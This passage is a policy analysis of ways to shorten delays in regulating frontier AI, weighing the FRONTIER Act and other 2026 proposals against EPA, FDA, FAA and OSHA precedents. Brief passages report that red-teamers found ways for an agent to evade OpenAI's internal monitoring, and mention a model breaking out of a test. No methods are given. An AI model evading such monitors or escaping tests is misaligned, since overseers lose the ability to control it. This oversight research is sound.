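Even Thierer, a strong critic of precautionary rules, accepts that they are most justified when harm is likely, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Money cannot undo the deaths at issue in the lawsuits over chatbots. Waiting is easiest to justify in the dispute over AI training, because most of the harm is lost income and courts can order payment later, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement suggests.

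The greater the harm, the sooner the experts must finish for waiting to be the better choice. In the model, if the harm is 100 a year, waiting is better only if the study takes less than eight months. If the harm is 50 a year, the limit rises to four years. CAISI's 22-day assessment of a Chinese AI model and the two-month review that Newsom ordered in September 2026 would both meet the eight-month limit. Newsom's first panel, which took nine months, would narrowly miss it, and the Copyright Office's 30 months would miss it by nearly two years.

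The last condition, that somebody notices the harm and reports it, is the easiest to neglect. Gans's argument for learning through use depends on it, and California's disclosure law did not meet it in the case of the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature that wants to wait can require companies to report harm while the experts work. Suppose harm is 100 a year and reporting costs companies 1 a year, a tenth of the cost of the full rule. The reports would pay for themselves if they shortened a two-year study by two months.

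## Ways to shorten the delay

Reports from companies make a delay less dangerous but not shorter. Legislators can shorten it by deciding in the law itself what happens if the experts are late, which duties don't need experts, and who does the checking. American agencies have decades of experience with most of these designs, nearly all of it outside AI.

Four federal proposals from 2026 would apply some of these approaches to frontier developers. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). After seven weeks of comments, they turned its sections on frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed the part that would override state laws, according to Capitol Releases. Two other bipartisan groups of House members have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act.

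| Proposal | Formal position |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026, without a bill number |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released on 19 November, with the bill text still to come |

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). An updated version followed in November. None of the four proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

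### Deadlines and statutory hammers

A deadline is easy for a legislature to set, and the records of OSHA and NIST suggest that it helps. But Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell examined about two decades of federal rulemaking in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) and found that statutory deadlines sped agencies up only modestly. They also warned that a deadline pulls staff away from other work, and the Copyright Office's AI report is an example of this.

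Statutory deadlines have a small effect because little happens to an agency that misses one. Somebody has to sue, and a judge who rules against the agency will usually just set a new date. A statutory hammer removes the need for a lawsuit by automatically imposing a set consequence when the agency misses its deadline.

The best-known example dates from 1984, when Congress lost patience with the EPA over hazardous waste. Congress banned companies from burying untreated waste instead of asking the agency to decide whether they could continue. The ban took effect in stages, starting with solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and ending with the last group of wastes in May 1990. Companies could keep using landfills only if the EPA had set a treatment standard and the waste met it, or if the agency had found that disposal would be safe.

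The EPA issued five main rules under this schedule, and each took effect on its due date. It published the one on solvents and dioxins on 7 November 1986, a day before the ban. Congress had set a milder consequence for two of the middle groups. If the EPA was late, companies could still use landfills that met certain technical requirements, as long as they certified that they had no practical alternative. The EPA missed the deadlines for many of those wastes and dealt with them only in 1990, when the alternative was a complete ban. The EPA was more punctual when the consequence of being late was severe.

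The ban also changed what industry wanted. Chemical companies normally gain from slow rulemaking because they can carry on as before. Under the 1984 law, slow rulemaking would have closed the landfills, so companies had reason to hand over their data and press for a standard.

Hurrying can lead to worse decisions, though. A federal appeals court later sent back parts of the EPA's work, including some of the 1990 rule. The Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for reviewing new drugs since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, found that drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed the data, and the corrected effect was smaller.

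A hammer, a consequence that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, also has to be one that legislators are willing to let happen. A threat to shut off every AI model in America because the Commerce Department was late with a regulation would not have been credible. Congress chose a milder consequence in a 1990 law on food labels, which said the agency's proposed rules would take effect if the final rules were late. An AI law could do the same, or it could bind developers to an existing text, such as the EU's code of practice, until the agency finished its own.

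Who bears the consequence of a missed deadline matters as much as how severe it is. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the riskiest models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that this makes the check depend on CAISI's capacity, and that many of the blueprint's requirements rely on evaluation methods nobody has written yet. Because the public would bear the consequence of a missed deadline, a developer would have little reason to help an understaffed CAISI work faster, whereas the 1984 law gave the waste industry a strong reason to help the EPA.

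The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for three rules: minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. The first two, at least, are large subjects, and the bill requires ordinary notice and comment for all three. The fastest of OSHA's 58 standards took 15 months, so the agency writing these rules will probably miss its deadlines, and the bill sets no explicit penalty for doing so.

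### Rules that bind first and take comments later

An agency can also handle public comments, the slowest part of rulemaking, after it issues a rule instead of before. American agencies may skip advance comment if they have good cause, such as an emergency, though courts have generally held that a tight deadline alone isn't enough. The agency issues an interim final rule, as the Commerce Department has done twice for AI chips, and promises to read the comments and revise the rule. This shortens, and sometimes eliminates, the delay between experts finishing their work and the rule becoming binding.

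Agencies do not always keep the promise to respond to comments after a rule is published. GAO's *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012) examined a sample of major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules after publishing them, but for 26 they neither issued a follow-up rule nor responded to the comments. Once a rule is in force, an agency with other work to do has little reason to reopen it.

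An expiry date on a temporary ban gives an agency a reason to finish its assessment. Illegal drugs resemble AI in one respect, because chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result before regulators have studied it. If the Drug Enforcement Administration finds an imminent hazard, it can ban a substance for two years, with a possible third, while scientists assess it. In December 2017 the agency gave notice that it would ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, and the order took effect 39 days later.

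The studies were unfinished when the temporary order was due to expire in February 2020, so Congress kept extending it until July 2025, when it made the ban permanent. Throughout, people faced criminal penalties for substances that in many cases nobody had tested. Legislators rarely want to be responsible for letting a ban lapse, so an expiry date may force a vote but not a review.

A temporary rule can also expire while it is still needed. An emergency standard from OSHA takes effect immediately, but the agency is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. In June 2021 OSHA issued one to protect health workers from Covid-19, and that December it withdrew most of it because the permanent version wasn't ready. Courts have also blocked four of the nine emergency standards OSHA issued before the pandemic, and part of a fifth.

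Expiring rules for AI models are still a proposal. In the Great American AI Act draft, the sections on transparency and audits would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That is a short time for a system that must first license its own auditors. If writing the rules took as long as the average in GAO's 2009 sample, the audit requirement would expire about a year before anyone could write the first report.

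### Duties in the statute, with details left to the agency

A legislature can avoid most agency delay by writing the duty into the statute, as California did in SB 53, and leaving the agency to set only the parts that will go out of date. Companies then have a rule to follow from a known date. The federal draft's main requirements closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so Congress could borrow text that developers already follow.

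The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes this approach to safety frameworks. One year after enactment, every large developer would have to publish a framework and follow it. The bill lists what the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the security of the model's weights and decisions about using a model inside the company. The agency's minimum requirements would add detail, but the statute's list would apply even if they were late. The bill therefore limits the damage from a missed deadline without a hammer provision.

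The FRONTIER Act also fixes part of the definition that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported in California. The bill counts "loss of control" as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue over whether the term covers a model that breaks out of a test but remains tightly constrained.

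The agency could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 3 × 10²⁵. The newer model would fall outside the law despite being just as capable. The bill tells the agency to target models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient training, but the agency could not lower the threshold to keep such models covered.

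This was probably deliberate. A power that only raises thresholds can free companies from duties but never add any, which makes it easier for members to vote for. But the more likely mistake is a threshold that has become too high, and correcting it would take another act of Congress, which would start the first interval again.

Federal duties could even lengthen the delay if they displaced state ones too soon. The July version of the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers about transparency, audits or incident reports, according to the section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. If that ban took effect at enactment, some state duties might stop up to a year before the federal ones began. The November update would instead make federal law a minimum, as the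 SAFE AI Act would.

### Private auditors with a public licence

Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the companies they check (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In theory this shortens the time between a request and the expert product, because the government must approve only the auditor, not every test. When hacking tests go out of date, an auditor can replace them the same week.

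Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. It would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This clause is useful because few regulators face any penalty for using old tests.

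Very large developers would still not have to hire a verification organisation until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no date for that licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August. If the first licence took another six months, developers would need a verifier by early 2029. If the rules instead took four years, the duty would start in September 2032. Congress could close most of that gap by setting a fixed date in the statute, after which developers would have to hire an auditor, licensed or not, that met basic tests of independence.

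The developer would choose and pay its own checkers. The bill bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars a company from tying the compliance auditor's pay to the result. Those rules are sensible, but the auditor would still want to be hired again next year.

The best evidence on how much that interest matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. Half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below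 the legal limit. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to record a plant as complying when it wasn't, and their plants then polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act resembles Gujarat's usual audit system more than the experimental one. Randomly assigning auditors would be awkward with only a few qualified organisations, but developers could still pay into a central fund, which the Under Secretary could use to pay the auditors. The bill does require GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. It would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits, though not those over deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

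Another question is whether companies could edit reports before the government sees them. A verification organisation would send its report to the government and the company simultaneously, so the company could not soften it first. The compliance audit is less clear, because one clause has the developer send the government a redacted copy, while another requires it to hand over an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. A company could black out trade secrets and security details in the public version of either document, and PolicyRisk says that verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

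### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have arranged outside evaluations without waiting for a law. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

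| Checker | Who chooses it | Who can edit the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed organisations | Nobody before the government sees the report |
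| Bank examiner | The government | The regulator |

No American law specifies who should pay such evaluators. METR has previously refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Banks pay for their examiners through fees to the regulator, so a bank can't stop paying an examiner it dislikes.

An outside evaluator working inside a company can shorten the first interval, from problem to request, by learning of a problem before it becomes an incident. In an early example, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning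 runs, a stage of training. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No agency could have written a rule on this subject in that time, or would have known that one was needed.

Redactions also limit what readers can verify. In the same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR tentatively agreed, but examples it could not publish led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who wanted to know how much weaker would need access that only the company can give.

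Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Whatever the reason, employees who read about the dismissals may be slower to answer an evaluator's questions.

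Bank examiners have government powers and still miss things. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a review of its own work at Wells Fargo, where staff had opened accounts customers never asked for. Its examiners knew in early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints related to sales incentives, but the agency did not impose a penalty until 2016. Being inside the bank gave the examiners this information, but nobody pressed the matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to a plant.

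*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI within six months, like those it sets for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens, and place examiners inside the companies to check the safeguards each level requires. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for a similar combination of binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. A standard would define what counts as a failure, which METR, an evaluator, currently has to decide for itself. But evaluators would again have to wait for someone to write the standard.

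### Power to stop a model for a fixed time

An emergency power lets the government act on a single model without a general rule. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce this power. After a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A verification organisation that saw such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours.

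The government never published its June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos. Under the bill, an order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to court in Washington. Congress would receive every order.

The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could get around that by giving another reason. In June, for example, the reported worry was foreign intelligence services, and an administration could arguably still issue an export order on that ground.

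It also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, announced the same day. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, which any such emergency power requires.

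The harder problem is defining what triggers the emergency power. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". California's recommendations refer to an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither phrase identifies the evidence an official would need. The FRONTIER Act is more precise because it uses SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage, but those thresholds make the power hard to use. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong forum post, also notes how high the trigger is. To use the power after the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, the Secretary would have had to argue that the next attack might kill dozens of people.

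Aviation regulators have used this power both to order corrections and to halt a product. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new instructions for pilots. Its analysts then estimated that without a proper fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

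The FAA had the staff, the data and the legal power, and still chose the milder order the first time. A regulator with emergency power over AI would face the same temptation, while dealing with richer companies and having less data. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months, which would have required a provisional order and seven consecutive final orders under the FRONTIER Act's limits. Fixed terms protect a company from an indefinite ban, but over 20 months they would also give it eight chances to argue that the danger has passed.

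### Money, pay and hiring

Most of the designs above assume that the agency has competent staff. The strongest evidence that more funding speeds up an agency's work comes from drug approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees to review their applications, and the agency has used the money to hire reviewers and meet its target dates. GAO reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.5 percent.

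Frontier developers could easily afford fees. The FRONTIER Act already charges them one, but only to cover the cost of the register of developers. If five very large developers split the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act draft would authorise for CAISI, each would pay $20 million, about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI to count as very large. The danger is that an agency that depends on such fees starts to treat the companies as customers, a complaint critics have made about drug review for thirty years.

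Pay is a separate obstacle, since most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, far less than a frontier AI developer offers. Congress can lift the cap, as it has for financial regulators, but an exemption can take years to put into effect. In December 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design a faster hiring system with higher pay for cybersecurity specialists. The department needed a regulation to set up the system and opened it in November 2021, almost seven years later. An AI law should include the pay scale and hiring rules in the statute so that the agency can hire experts quickly.

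According to its sponsors' summary, none of the July FRONTIER Act's nine sections provides a budget or special hiring powers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the Under Secretary who must write all the rules is created only by one line in the definitions. The earlier draft would have given the job to CAISI, moved CAISI out of NIST and funded it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The November update reportedly adds an Office of AI Security, which would at least give the Under Secretary somewhere to put staff.

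### The designs compared

In the table, "yes" means that a design can shorten the interval if it works as intended.

| Design | Problem to request | Request to expert product | Product to binding rule | Rule to compliance | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deadline | No | Yes, modestly | Yes, modestly | No | Tried: NIST's framework |
| Statutory hammer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not tried in the US; the EU's fallback for its code of practice came close |
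| Interim rule | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Tried: AI chip exports |
| Expiring duties | No | Yes, if renewal depends on a review | No | No | Proposed: Great American AI Act |
| Duties in the statute | No | Yes | Yes | No | Tried: SB 53 |
| Agency updates to thresholds | Yes, for later changes | No | No | No | Proposed: FRONTIER Act, upwards only |
| Licensed private auditors | No | Yes, once licensed | No | No | Law passed in California, not yet running; proposed federally |
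| Evaluators inside companies | Yes | Yes | No | No | Tried by agreement: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Time-limited emergency order | No | No | Yes, for one model | Yes, for one model | Proposed; the June 2026 export order was an improvised version |
| Money, pay and hiring powers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Tried in Britain; proposed in the US |
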